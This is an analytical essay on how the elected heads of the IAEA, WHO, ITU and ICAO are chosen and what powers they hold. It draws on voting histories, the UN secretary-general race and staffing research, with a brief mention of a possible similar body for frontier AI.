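# How elected heads of international organizations have shaped technical risk regimes

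## The four organizations and the powers of their heads

The executive head of an international organization is its top official, who may be called director general, secretary-general or president of the council. Member states choose the head, usually for a few years at a time. In most organizations the head runs the secretariat, a permanent international staff whose members may not take orders from any government. The head answers to a governing body, such as a board, council or assembly, where the states vote on money, rules and policy.

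Four international organizations with elected heads manage hazards that cross borders and need expert judgment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with nuclear material, the World Health Organization (WHO) with epidemics, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with radio interference and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) with air safety. A technical risk regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that states use to handle such a hazard. Scholars disagree about how much the head of such a regime matters, and the question is relevant to proposals for a similar body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems.

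### Hazards and governing bodies

Enriched uranium and plutonium can fuel a power station or a bomb. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute of 1956, therefore gives the agency the tasks of spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy and running safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether anyone has turned nuclear material to military use. A Board of Governors directs the work. Each outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region that those ten leave out, and the General Conference of all members elects twenty-two more. The Director General is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a breach occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it and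 informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The hazard the WHO deals with is disease that spreads between countries. Each member has one vote in the World Health Assembly. Under the WHO's Constitution, the Assembly elects thirty-four members, and each names one person to the Executive Board, who should be technically qualified in health. The Director-General is the chief technical and administrative officer, subject to the Board's authority. The Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. The most important are the International Health Regulations, which create a formal alarm called the public health emergency of international concern. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the amended articles of the Regulations, with that year's changes marked.

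Radio stations in neighbouring countries can interfere with each other, and satellites compete for orbital positions as well as frequencies. The ITU allocates bands of the spectrum, registers the frequencies that states assign to their stations, and works on common technical standards. Its supreme organ, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years, and a Council limited to a quarter of the membership acts on its behalf between meetings. Unusually, the secretariat has three bureaux alongside the General Secretariat, for radiocommunication, standardization and development. Under the ITU's Constitution, the conference elects the director of each bureau, as well as the Secretary-General and the Deputy Secretary-General. All five must come from different countries. The conference also elects the members of the part-time Radio Regulations Board, which approves the rules for registering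 frequencies. Board members serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and stay out of decisions about their own governments.

ICAO, founded by the Chicago Convention of 1944, exists so that aircraft can cross borders without meeting different safety rules. An Assembly of all members elects thirty-six states to a Council, which oversees the secretariat and makes the diplomatic and technical decisions that arise between Assemblies. ICAO divides the role that one person fills at the IAEA or the WHO. A President chairs the Council without a vote, and a Secretary General, whom the Council appoints, runs the staff.

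### What the heads may do

The table compares the five posts. It draws on the founding texts of the IAEA, the WHO and the ITU, the health regulations, ICAO's published text of the Chicago Convention, and the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, which sets out the Secretary-General's duties in detail.

| Post | May do alone | Needs the governing body | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
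| IAEA Director General | Appoint and organize staff; draft the first budget estimates | The budget; staff regulations; a formal finding of non-compliance; a report of it to the Security Council | The duty to pass on inspectors' reports of non-compliance; the suspension of a member |
| WHO Director-General | Declare an international emergency; pick the experts who advise on it; issue temporary recommendations; appoint staff under the Assembly's regulations | The budget; emergency measures under the Constitution | The choice of regional directors; the adoption of regulations |
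| ITU Secretary-General | Appoint staff, on the directors' proposals where a bureau is concerned; take urgent decisions against a majority of the other four elected officials, with written reasons to the Council | The budget; major reorganization | The choice of the deputy and the three directors; frequency rules; votes in the Council and at conferences |
| ICAO Council President | Convene the Council and represent it | Any further function, which the Council must assign | Votes in the Council, including those on standards and disputes |
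| ICAO Secretary General | Direct the staff from day to day | The method of hiring, and staff pay | The adoption of standards; the settlement of disputes |

The WHO Director-General has the strongest single power in the table, which is to decide whether an outbreak is an international emergency. No body of states votes on the decision. The Director-General forms a preliminary view and consults the affected country. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which temporary recommendations to issue. If they have not agreed within forty-eight hours, the committee also advises on whether the emergency exists. In both cases the Director-General, who also selects the committee, makes the final decision. The regulations recommend, but do not require, that the committee include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The temporary recommendations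 lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and states are free to ignore them.

At the IAEA, the head's power is less visible. The Director General cannot lawfully withhold an inspector's report of non-compliance or declare a state in breach. But the Statute does not set a standard of proof for inspectors, or specify how hard to press a state that answers slowly or how bluntly to word a report to the Board. A Director General who controls the staff has considerable discretion over all three before any vote takes place.

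The heads of the ITU and ICAO have less power over technical decisions. The ITU Secretary-General manages the money and most of the staff, but attends conferences only "in an advisory capacity". A government that objects to a frequency decision by the radio bureau appeals to the Radio Regulations Board. The Secretary-General's budget proposals are also constrained, since one version must show no growth in the unit used to calculate members' dues. ICAO's page *Council President* describes the President chiefly as a consensus builder among the Council's thirty-six states. ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention* quotes Article 84, under which the Council itself decides disputes that states have failed to settle by negotiation, with the parties abstaining.

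According to earlier work on delegation cited in *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2022), states give officials more authority in technical fields than in security, where they have more to lose by giving up control. The contrast between the WHO and the IAEA fits this theory. The ITU and ICAO fit it badly, because they are the most purely technical of the four organizations and their heads have the least to decide. States did delegate authority there, at least at the ITU, but to a board of specialists and separately elected directors rather than to the head.

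### What "elected" covers

The four organizations choose their heads by different procedures, though all the heads are commonly described as elected. The IAEA Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. At the WHO, the Board nominates a candidate and the Assembly makes the appointment. Only the ITU holds a direct election among all member states. Each government may nominate only its own nationals, and a winner may serve at most two terms in the same post. ICAO's thirty-six Council states elect the President for three years, renewable once, while the Secretary General is appointed. The majority rules also differ, as does the size of the electorate. A candidate for the ITU post needs support from across the whole membership, while a candidate for the ICAO presidency can win with the votes of a few dozen governments at most.

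Once in office, the heads all pledge not to seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The ITU's Constitution also asks states to avoid, "as far as possible", recalling their nationals from its five elected posts between conferences. Governments can still withhold money or a vote at the next election.

### Cox's claim and its rival

Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who was also an official of the International Labour Organization (ILO), made the best-known case for the importance of the individual. In *The Executive Head* (1969) he wrote that how well the head leads "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far an international organization expands its remit and its authority. The idea came from comparing Albert Thomas, the ILO's first director, with Sir Eric Drummond, the first secretary-general of the League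 of Nations, who had a very different notion of the job. The League failed in the late 1930s, while the ILO appeared to succeed. The summary reprinted in Cox and Sinclair's *The executive head* (1996) asks whether the League's story would have changed with Thomas in charge. Drummond seems to have thought that the nature of the post would have defeated Thomas too. There is more agreement that the ILO would have become little more than a technical information bureau under Drummond's approach.

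Cox called the essay preliminary and hedged the claim with "may prove." The claim is also about the growth of an organization. A head can enlarge an organization's authority without making anyone safer, or handle a dangerous outbreak well without strengthening the organization. In a regime that manages a hazard, handling the hazard well matters more than growth, and Cox's claim does not cover it.

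The rival view holds that heads carry out what powerful states want, or at least what they will tolerate. Wouters and Odermatt (2016) describe this view in *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions* before arguing for one more generous to heads. Under the rival view, member states hold the power to drive change, and even a secretary-general who seems to have changed an organization was still working within their will. Takahashi and colleagues trace the strongest version to the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found in 1999 that heads cannot exert independent influence. States can keep heads in check by demanding regular reports, which scholars call police-patrol oversight, or by stepping in when someone complains, which they call fire-alarm oversight. Heads are also constrained by formal rules, by limits others set on their budget and staff, and by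 an office culture that resists change.

Governments may choose heads without bold ideas in the first place, a possibility that comparisons of individual personalities tend to leave out. If they do, a timid record is weak evidence about the office, because a bolder person might have used powers that the timid one did not. This would explain why heads so seldom defy powerful states, and it would place the cause partly in the choice of person, which is roughly what Cox thought mattered.

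Neither side denies that states set the limits, but they disagree about whether results within those limits depend on who holds the post. A head most plausibly has room to act when governments disagree with each other or do not know what they want, a condition that Takahashi and colleagues draw from several earlier studies. Wouters and Odermatt likewise expect individual leaders to matter most in a crisis.

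### How to tell whether a head mattered

The dispute is too general to settle as a whole, but it can be examined in particular decisions. It is reasonable to conclude that a head mattered if the office left real discretion, another head acted differently in a similar case, and states had not already settled the outcome.

Discretion is the easiest of these to establish because it is largely set out in the founding texts. The WHO Director-General has discretion over declaring an emergency, while the President of the ICAO Council has none over the Council's vote on an aviation standard. The President's persuasion before the vote could still count as influence if there were good evidence of it.

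Comparing one head with another is the main way to judge whether the person explains a decision. Thomas and Drummond are a poor comparison, because they ran different organizations with different tasks, and the League had to deal with wars of aggression. A much better comparison is between two people who held the same post and faced the same sort of event under the same rules. If both acted alike, the post or the circumstances probably explain the decision.

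It is hardest to find out whether states had already settled the matter before the head acted. A head may announce a decision that the main governments agreed on in private the week before. A head may also guess what they will accept and never test the limit, so that deference looks like agreement in the record. Board minutes, memoirs and leaked correspondence help, though people who write memoirs have reason to overstate their own influence.

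Even a careful case study of this kind is weak evidence. There are very few heads to compare. Toshiyuki Onuma, who took office on 1 January 2026, is by ICAO's count only the seventh President of its Council. Circumstances, and sometimes rules, also change from one head to the next, so two outbreaks a decade apart are never quite comparable. Since the 2024 amendments, for example, a WHO Director-General who declares an emergency must also decide whether it is a "pandemic emergency", which no earlier Director-General had to do.

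The choice of cases also biases the literature. Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2025), in *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations*, observe that research has advanced through studies of prominent individuals. Scholars have written at length about Dag Hammarskjöld and Kofi Annan at the UN and Gro Harlem Brundtland at the WHO, but much less about heads who had no lasting influence, so the literature probably overstates what an ordinary head can do. Larger datasets only partly correct this. Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa's dataset covers eighteen organizations with broad mandates, such as the UN and the African Union, but none of the four technical bodies.

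Personal influence is therefore likely in a case that meets all the conditions, but the conditions do not show how large it was. If no other head faced a similar situation, there is often no way to tell.

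## How the heads are chosen

The rules for choosing the heads differ in how many governments vote and how few can block a candidate. A winning coalition is the smallest number of votes that elects someone, and a blocking minority is the smallest number that prevents it. If a candidate needs 24 of 35 votes, 12 opponents can block the election, because only 23 votes remain. The table gives both figures for each body, assuming every member votes. It also includes the UN Security Council for comparison, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate for UN Secretary-General.

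| Body | Rule | Votes to win | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board (35) | Two-thirds | 24 | 12 |
| WHO Executive Board (34), naming candidates | Majority | 18 | 17 |
| World Health Assembly (194 members in 2017), first ballot | Two-thirds | 130 | 65 |
| World Health Assembly, last ballot | Majority | 98 | 97 |
| ITU Plenipotentiary Conference (194) | Majority | 98 | 97 |
| ICAO Council (36) | Majority | 19 | 18 |
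| UN Security Council (15) | Nine votes and no veto | 9 | 7, or one permanent member |

Under a simple majority, electing a candidate takes nearly the same number of votes as blocking one, so a group that can block one candidate can usually elect another. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of the voters can block any candidate but can't elect their own without support from others.

### Two-thirds of the IAEA Board

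Any IAEA member may nominate a candidate, who need not be one of its nationals. Rauf (2019), who had worked in the office of two Directors General, described the next steps in *The IAEA*. The Board's chair first looks for a consensus and may hold non-binding straw polls. If that fails, the Board votes in closed session and drops the candidate with the fewest votes after each round. Anyone who reaches two-thirds of the votes cast wins. The last two candidates get up to three more rounds. If neither reaches two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate", and the Board votes yes or no on that person, then if necessary on the other. If both fail, the chair calls for new nominations and the process starts again.

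The Board must then formally appoint the winner, and the General Conference must approve the appointment. The Statute does not limit the number of four-year terms. The Japan Times (2019) compared the vote, which uses a wooden ballot box and has two lawyers as witnesses, to the conclave that elects a pope.

The make-up of the Board matters as much as the two-thirds rule. Even if all twenty-two elected members vote together, they are two votes short of the majority a candidate needs. The thirteen designated members, most of them advanced in nuclear technology, have one vote more than they need to block a candidate. No state has a formal veto, but the nuclear-advanced states have something close to one when they vote together.

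In 2009 Yukiya Amano of Japan and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa competed to succeed Mohamed ElBaradei as head of the IAEA. The contest split the agency's Board between richer and poorer countries, according to PBS News Hour's *IAEA Members Hit Stalemate on New Leadership* (2009). On 27 March Amano led Minty by 23 votes to 12, but was one vote short of the two-thirds he needed. The Board then voted yes or no on each man. Amano got 22 yes votes with one abstention, and Minty got 15, according to World Nuclear News' *Start again in Vienna* (2009). A leaked American cable published by WikiLeaks (2009) attributed the result to Minty's "blocking third", which had held firm. The cable also recorded a worry among Board members that the contest would delay decisions on Iran and the budget.

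Three new candidates entered, but none broke the deadlock. In a straw poll on 9 June, Amano received 20 votes, Minty 11, Luis Echávarri of Spain 4 and the other two candidates none (IAEA, 2009). On 2 July the Board dropped Echávarri after one round, and Amano led Minty 23 to 12 in each of the next three. Amano finally won a yes-or-no vote, again with 23 votes, because one member's abstention cut the votes cast to 34 and the number needed to win from 24 to 23 (World Nuclear News, *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership*, 2009).

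There was also an abstention in March, but it did not help Amano. His total fell from 23 to 22 that day, so the member who abstained had probably been one of his supporters. In July his total held, which suggests that the abstention came from Minty's side. Because the ballot was secret, neither inference is certain. But the arithmetic means that a government unwilling to vote for a candidate can still elect him by abstaining instead of voting against him.

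The 2019 contest, held after Amano died in office, moved much faster. Rafael Grossi of Argentina led the first ballot with 15 votes, against 14 for Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting head, and 5 for Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso. Once Zerbo was out, Feruta led by 17 to 16, the IAEA reported. A week later the IAEA (2019) announced that Grossi led by 20 to 14. On 29 October Grossi won by 24 to 10, with one abstention, according to Webb and Kimball (2019). He needed 23 votes to win. The United States and Brazil had supported him from the start, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

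Feruta had seventeen votes, five more than he needed to block his opponent, but his blocking minority lasted only about a week. Minty had exactly the twelve he needed and kept them for more than three months. Minty's supporters may have held together longer because they shared the grievances of poorer countries, while Feruta's had less in common, but the ballot is secret, so this is a guess. The voting rule favors a candidate whom opponents can tolerate. Amano and Grossi were both ambassadors, and both won the last few votes they needed without winning over the other camp.

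### The WHO before and after the reform

Before the 2017 election, the WHO's Executive Board largely chose the Director-General. The WHO's *Election of the Director-General of the World Health Organization* (2010) describes the procedure. Governments proposed candidates, and the Board could reject one as unqualified only by consensus. It cut the field to five by secret ballot, interviewed each of them for an hour and voted until one had a majority. The Assembly of all members could then accept or reject that one candidate by a two-thirds vote.

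Eighteen governments could therefore decide who the only candidate would be. Rejecting that candidate would have taken sixty-five other governments and left the organization without a chosen head. The two-thirds requirement was a compromise. Some states had wanted the Board to send the Assembly several names if it tied repeatedly. According to a WHO paper, they dropped the idea on the understanding that the single nominee would need a two-thirds majority.

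The Board now normally sends three names to the Assembly. Any member may propose one or more people. The Board screens them and interviews those it shortlists. Each Board member then votes for three candidates, and a candidate needs a majority to go forward. WHO's *Post of Director-General* (2021) shows that the Assembly must elect the winner by a "clear and strong majority", which means two-thirds in the first ballot. Slides by the organization's lawyers, WHO's *Election of the Director-General*, describe up to four rounds with different thresholds. In the last round a simple majority decides between the two front-runners, as The Express Tribune's *Reform on the menu as WHO votes for new chief* explained on the eve of the first such vote. Unlike the IAEA's rule, this one is almost certain to produce a winner. The term is five years, renewable once.

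The three-name ballot favours candidates with broad support. A candidate can come first by being everyone's second or third preference, while the strong support of a minority counts for little. In January 2017 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of Ethiopia appeared on 30 of the 34 Board members' papers, Sania Nishtar of Pakistan on 28 and David Nabarro of Britain on 18, the minimum for a majority. These totals do not show how many members had each candidate as their first choice. Devex reported surprise in Geneva at the elimination of two Europeans, Philippe Douste-Blazy, one of the favourites, and Flavia Bustreo, who had come second the day before.

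Regional alliances then help candidates in the Assembly. Before the vote, Devex noted that the 55-member African Union and the 79-member African, Caribbean and Pacific group had both endorsed Tedros. Their memberships overlap heavily, so the numbers cannot be added. Still, 79 states would be more than enough to block a win in the first ballot and only 19 short of a majority in the last. Endorsements are not binding in a secret ballot, but a candidate who starts with that many friendly governments needs far less support from the rest. Tedros won in May 2017 and stood unopposed for his second term.

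The race to succeed him is under way. WHO's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) gives the timetable: nominations closed on 24 September 2026, the Board will choose the finalists early in 2027, the Assembly will vote in May, and the new term begins on 16 August. By 20 October seven people had declared, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO DG Elections 2027* (2026):

- Hans Kluge (Belgium)
- María Neira (Spain)
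- Gevorg Tamamyan (Armenia)
- Hanan Balkhy (Saudi Arabia)
- Hanan Al-Kuwari (Qatar)
- Budi Sadikin (Indonesia)
- Song Li (China)

Kluge and Balkhy ran the WHO's regional offices for Europe and the eastern Mediterranean before going on leave to campaign. Three of the seven candidates come from the European region and two from the eastern Mediterranean. Sharing a region does candidates little harm in the Board's vote, because a member can write down two from the same region and one other. In the Assembly, each government has one vote per ballot, so two finalists from the same region could split that region's support.

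A government may also keep its nominee's name sealed until November. Sassmannshausen (2026) pointed out in *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge* that such a candidate can campaign for weeks out of public view. Song Li's nomination became public only in October. Health Policy Watch reported that China will also have a seat on the Board that picks the finalists.

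### Majorities at the ITU and ICAO

Each ITU member has one vote for each of the five elected posts. Governments must nominate candidates at least four weeks before the Plenipotentiary Conference. The delegates elect the Secretary-General first, then the deputy, then the three bureau directors in parallel. A winner needs more than half the valid votes of the delegations present and eligible, and states in arrears cannot vote. If three ballots produce no majority, a fourth decides between the top two. At least six hours must pass between ballots, and at least twelve before the fourth, unless the conference decides otherwise.

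Terms last four years. The two-term limit applies to each post separately, so an official who has served in one may run for another. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States directed the development bureau, which works with poorer countries on telecommunications, before she ran for Secretary-General. In 2022 she beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25. She was re-elected unopposed on 12 November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes. The deputy's election was close enough to need a third round (The Peninsula, *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round*, 2026).

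Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau, Bogdan-Martin's former bureau. The other posts went to candidates from Bahrain, France and Japan. Alexander (2026), a former American official, noted in the commentary *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that no African held any of the five posts and that the votes had shut Russia out. She credited democracies with keeping control of the ITU's leadership, though one winner came from Bahrain, a monarchy.

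Africa's result shows that under majority rule, a region with roughly a quarter of the votes can lose every contest for the top posts. African states hold 13 of the 48 seats on the ITU Council by right because the seats are divided among regions, but the five top officials need only come from different countries. On the IAEA Board, the same share of votes would be within a few votes of blocking a candidate. Majority rule favors candidates whom delegates from many countries already know and no large coalition opposes, so a Russian candidate had little chance after the invasion of Ukraine.

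Under the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides by a majority of its members, so the same nineteen governments can choose both the President and the Secretary General. The President need not be a Council representative. If a representative is elected, their state sends a replacement, since the President has no vote. The most recently elected President, Toshiyuki Onuma of Japan, succeeded Salvatore Sciacchitano of Italy. Most ICAO members take part only indirectly, by electing the Council. The delegations that vote meet regularly in Montreal, which favours insiders in aviation diplomacy over people with a public following.

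### The five-state veto

The UN gives five named states a veto over the choice of its head, which no technical body does. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, which appoints the Secretary-General. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a candidate, as one did in the last poll before António Guterres won in 2016, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. Members test candidates in straw polls by marking "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In the later polls, the permanent members use red ballots to reveal likely vetoes.

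Guterres's second term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council's tenth straw poll for his successor, on 30 November, had no winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes to encourage and 4 to discourage, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana each had 8 to 5, with one permanent member against Nusseibeh and two against Rodrigues Birkett. Grossi, who was running while still head of the IAEA, had 7 to 8, with three permanent members against him. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these figures. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), citing leaked results, also had Grynspan in front.

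Grynspan's eleven votes are 73 per cent of the Council, a share that would have been enough on the IAEA Board. In the Council, any one of the five permanent members can veto a candidate with that much support, so the candidate with the best prospects may be one with fewer supporters but also fewer opponents among the five. Ten days before the tenth poll, three permanent members had voted to discourage Nusseibeh. In the tenth poll only one did, and diplomats were treating her as one of the two serious contenders.

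The rules include no final round that forces a result. In 1981 China blocked Kurt Waldheim, the United States blocked Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, and sixteen ballots failed. The Council's president ended the deadlock by persuading both men to step aside, and Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru emerged from a new field. In November 2026 Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, made a similar appeal to candidates without enough support, according to *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026). By early December he was talking of contingency plans, and some diplomats expected a senior official to act as caretaker. Precedents include appointing an acting Secretary-General, as with U Thant in 1961, and briefly extending the incumbent's term.

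### Turns, posts and promises

Candidates and their governments offer several things in return for votes. The most open offer is a turn at the top post under regional rotation, the unwritten expectation that the post passes from one part of the world to the next. Rotation has the most support at the UN, but governments there still disagree about whether it is a principle. It influences who enters a race more reliably than who wins. Western Europeans have served eight terms as Secretary-General, Asians four, Africans three, Latin Americans two and Eastern Europeans none. In 2016 it was generally thought to be Eastern Europe's turn, but the Council chose Guterres, who is Portuguese. *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (Lederer, 2026) describes the current race as Latin America's turn by tradition, yet Nusseibeh, who is from another region, is a serious candidate.

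Regions can also trade turns. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, wrote that Asian states backed a second term for Kofi Annan in 2001 in exchange for African support for an Asian in 2006. Ban Ki-moon of South Korea won in 2006. The bargain would explain why so few candidates from other regions ran that year, but Bolton's memoir is the main evidence for it.

Developing countries tried to make rotation a rule at the IAEA. *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (IAEA, 1991) records the Philippine governor's complaint that every head so far had come from two Western countries, the United States and Sweden. He blamed the designated members' "prospective veto" and proposed a limit of two terms. Poland's governor answered that competence should come first, and France opposed any limit on terms. The Board adopted a timetable for nominations but no rule on rotation.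 The next three heads nevertheless came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina. At the WHO, some regional groups began pressing for compulsory rotation in 2006, and others rejected it just as firmly. Under the WHO's reformed rules, its Board need only pay "due regard" to geography.

Candidates can also win support by promising senior posts. In 1996 France appeared to oppose Annan through several rounds and then gave way. Security Council Report describes a general understanding that France changed its mind after it was promised a senior UN position. A candidate gives up little by making such a promise before the election, but it can put a government's choice in charge of a department. At the IAEA in March 2009, developing countries linked term limits to the distribution of senior posts.

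Candidates can campaign on programmes more openly, because they can offer them to everyone. Both regional directors in the WHO race promise to move power and resources from Geneva to country offices. This may be sound management, but it also appeals to the governments that host those offices and vote in the Assembly.

There is less evidence about the role of money. In 2009 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the whole UN system, reported allegations that candidates or their governments had offered delegates gifts, trips, jobs, contracts or donations in exchange for votes. Rauf added loans between governments and vote swaps across organizations to the inspectors' list, but gave no example. He also objected to the IAEA's separate vote on a "leading candidate", because it identifies a few wavering states whose votes would decide the election and leaves time to approach them. He proposed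 holding the final rounds without a break, which is the opposite of the ITU's practice. The secret ballot discourages such deals because a buyer cannot check whether a government kept its promise. It gives the least protection on a small board, where repeated tallies show how many votes have changed. The WHO's code of conduct asks states and candidates to disclose their campaign activities and funding, but it is a political understanding and not legally binding.

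### Do broad majorities produce cautious heads?

Many people suspect that the need for a broad majority rules out bold candidates. They reason that a candidate who must satisfy two-thirds of a board, or all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, has to avoid making enemies, so the winner will be someone who has offended nobody and has little wish to offend anyone.

The UN has the strictest selection rule, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, but several secretaries-general still came into conflict with permanent members that had accepted them. The Soviet Union accepted Dag Hammarskjöld in 1953 and demanded his resignation in 1960 over the UN's operation in the Congo. Boutros Boutros-Ghali won eleven votes in 1991 with none against, and the United States vetoed his second term five years later. Kofi Annan had the support of all fifteen Council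 members in 1996 and later called the American-led invasion of Iraq illegal. In each case, a state that could have blocked the candidate did not foresee the conflict. Ban Ki-moon, who won fourteen of the fifteen votes in his last straw poll and had a reputation for caution, better fits the suspicion that the veto favors cautious candidates.

The IAEA offers a cleaner comparison because its rule stayed the same. The same procedure can evidently produce quite different heads. ElBaradei and Amano both needed two-thirds of the Board, but by 2005 the United States was trying to deny ElBaradei a third term, whereas Amano was the candidate Western governments had wanted. The WHO's old procedure produced both Gro Harlem Brundtland, who confronted China during the SARS outbreak of 2003, and Margaret Chan, whose critics accused her of declaring an emergency over Ebola too late.

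This is only a partial refutation. Hammarskjöld and Annan are famous partly because they clashed with powerful states, and a list of all heads would include more quiet ones. The ITU and ICAO elect their heads by simple majority, but they can't serve as a control group because those heads have too little power over technical decisions for boldness to show. The required majority is also a poor measure of how broad a winner's support was. Bogdan-Martin needed only a simple majority in 2022 and won about 85 per cent of the votes cast for the two candidates. Grossi needed two-thirds in 2019 and won 71 per cent.

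When an election requires a large majority, a minority of voters can block a candidate, but only on the basis of what they know when they vote. The rule therefore screens out people whose views on the most divisive issue are already public, and favours diplomats and insiders who have never had to take a side in their own name. These candidates may have stayed silent out of caution or because they spent their careers speaking for a government, and voters cannot reliably tell which before the winner takes office.

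## What a head's nationality changes

Heads pledge independence, but governments still spend years of diplomacy trying to get their own nationals into these posts, evidently expecting some benefit. The benefit researchers have measured best is jobs for other people from the same country.

### Jobs for compatriots

One research team collected staff records from twenty-five UN agencies, including the IAEA, the WHO, the ITU and ICAO, for 1996 to 2022. For each country in each agency, the team recorded whether one of its nationals was head or deputy head, and how much the number of its nationals in professional posts grew over the next year. These posts are held by experts whom agencies recruit worldwide. The team separately tracked general service staff, who do support work and are usually hired locally.

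Rich countries with large diplomatic services win more top posts and also have more staff, so a simple comparison between countries would mislead. The team therefore used fixed effects, comparing each country with itself in the same agency in years when it did and did not hold a top post. It also removed trends common to all countries in a given year. This amounts to a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in staff for countries that gained a post with the change over the same years for countries that did not.

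Holding a top post added just under four percentage points to the yearly growth of a country's professional staff. Other things being equal, a country with 100 professionals in an agency would have about 104 after one year and about 120 after five. The gain is large compared with the sample's average growth of 2.3 per cent a year, but small in absolute terms for most countries. A country with ten professionals would gain two in five years. The team found no effect on general service staff.

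The five-year figure may be too high because it assumes that the gain continues at the same pace, while some of the team's estimates show it shrinking after the start. The same estimates provide some evidence against the reverse explanation, that countries with a growing presence go on to win the post. Before one of its nationals took office, a country's staff grew no faster than other countries' staff. But the team counted heads and deputies together, so there is no separate figure for the top post.

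The team tested two channels, one of which is voluntary contributions. These are optional payments that the donor can often tie to a purpose, and donors sometimes supply staff for the projects they fund. Countries with a national in a top post gave more, and countries that gave more had more staff. The effect also looked stronger in agencies that get 40 per cent or less of their budget from compulsory dues, as this explanation predicts, but the difference could be due to chance.

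The other channel is closer contact between the agency and the head's home country, which the team measured by counting news reports of the two cooperating. These reports increased when someone from that country led the agency. After accounting for them, the team could no longer distinguish the remaining effect of the post from zero. But news reports are a poor measure of contact, since journalists may write more about an agency and a country simply because the head comes from there.

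Countries close to the head's own also gained. The team measured closeness by how similarly governments voted in the UN General Assembly, and then by shared membership of regional organizations such as the European Union and the African Union. On both measures, a country's professional staff grew more when its partners held top posts, and the gain was clear among developing countries. It persisted when the team counted only partners that speak a different language, so ease of working together can't be the whole explanation. This gain may matter more for bloc politics than the gain to the home country, because governments have a reason to vote for a candidate from another state in their group if the headship would bring them jobs too.

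Rich countries made most of their gains before 2010, while developing countries have made measurable gains only since then. In the same period, more Chinese nationals became agency heads, including Houlin Zhao at the ITU, while no Russian headed any of the twenty-five agencies.

In its last test, the team examined whether the mix of nationalities on an agency's staff was related to its performance. It measured concentration by squaring each nationality's share of the staff and adding up the results. Ten nationalities with a tenth each give a score of 0.1, while one with half the staff and five others with a tenth each give 0.3. Agencies with more concentrated professional staff had lower performance ratings. The evidence is thin, because the ratings cover only fourteen of the agencies, and the WHO is the only one of the four technical bodies among them. The ratings also come from donor governments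 and a network of donors, who may be harsher on agencies where they have less influence. The team called the finding only suggestive.

### Posts that stay with one country

Some countries keep senior UN posts without winning a contest each time. In 1992 the General Assembly declared that, as a general rule, a country's national should not succeed a compatriot in a senior post. *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, lists thirty posts that have passed between compatriots since 2007. Eight Americans in a row have run UNICEF, the children's fund, since 1947. Six French nationals have headed peacekeeping since 1997, and four Chinese nationals have headed the department for economic and social affairs since 2007. Ban Ki-moon allocated several of these posts to particular countries at the start of his term, and António Guterres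 kept the arrangement.

The list probably overstates the pattern a little, because ten of the thirty posts had only two holders from the same country, which could happen by accident. Accident can't explain six French heads of peacekeeping in a row. The UN's humanitarian office is another clear case. In October 2024, after governments had repeated the rule against monopolies in that year's Pact for the Future, Guterres appointed Tom Fletcher, the sixth Briton in succession to lead the office, according to IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*. The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3 per cent of the UN's membership but received more than 20 per cent of senior UN appointments between 1995 and 2022.

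The list of thirty posts leaves out the UN's specialized agencies, including the WHO, the ITU and ICAO, and related organizations such as the IAEA. Of these four, the IAEA came closest to having a reserved headship, as its early heads were American and Swedish.

Some countries that are not permanent members also do well. Another dataset records the nationality of the people in roughly eighty of the most senior UN posts each year from 1947 to 2007. Relative to population, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the posts, while China held about 1 per cent of the posts on average. Between 1965 and 2005, the share of posts held by Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose from 41 to 45 per cent, although their share of world population fell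 from 18 to 13 per cent.

The best predictor of senior posts was investment in diplomacy. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This is only a correlation, and ambitious governments may pursue both, but it suggests that senior posts go to governments that work for them as well as to powerful ones.

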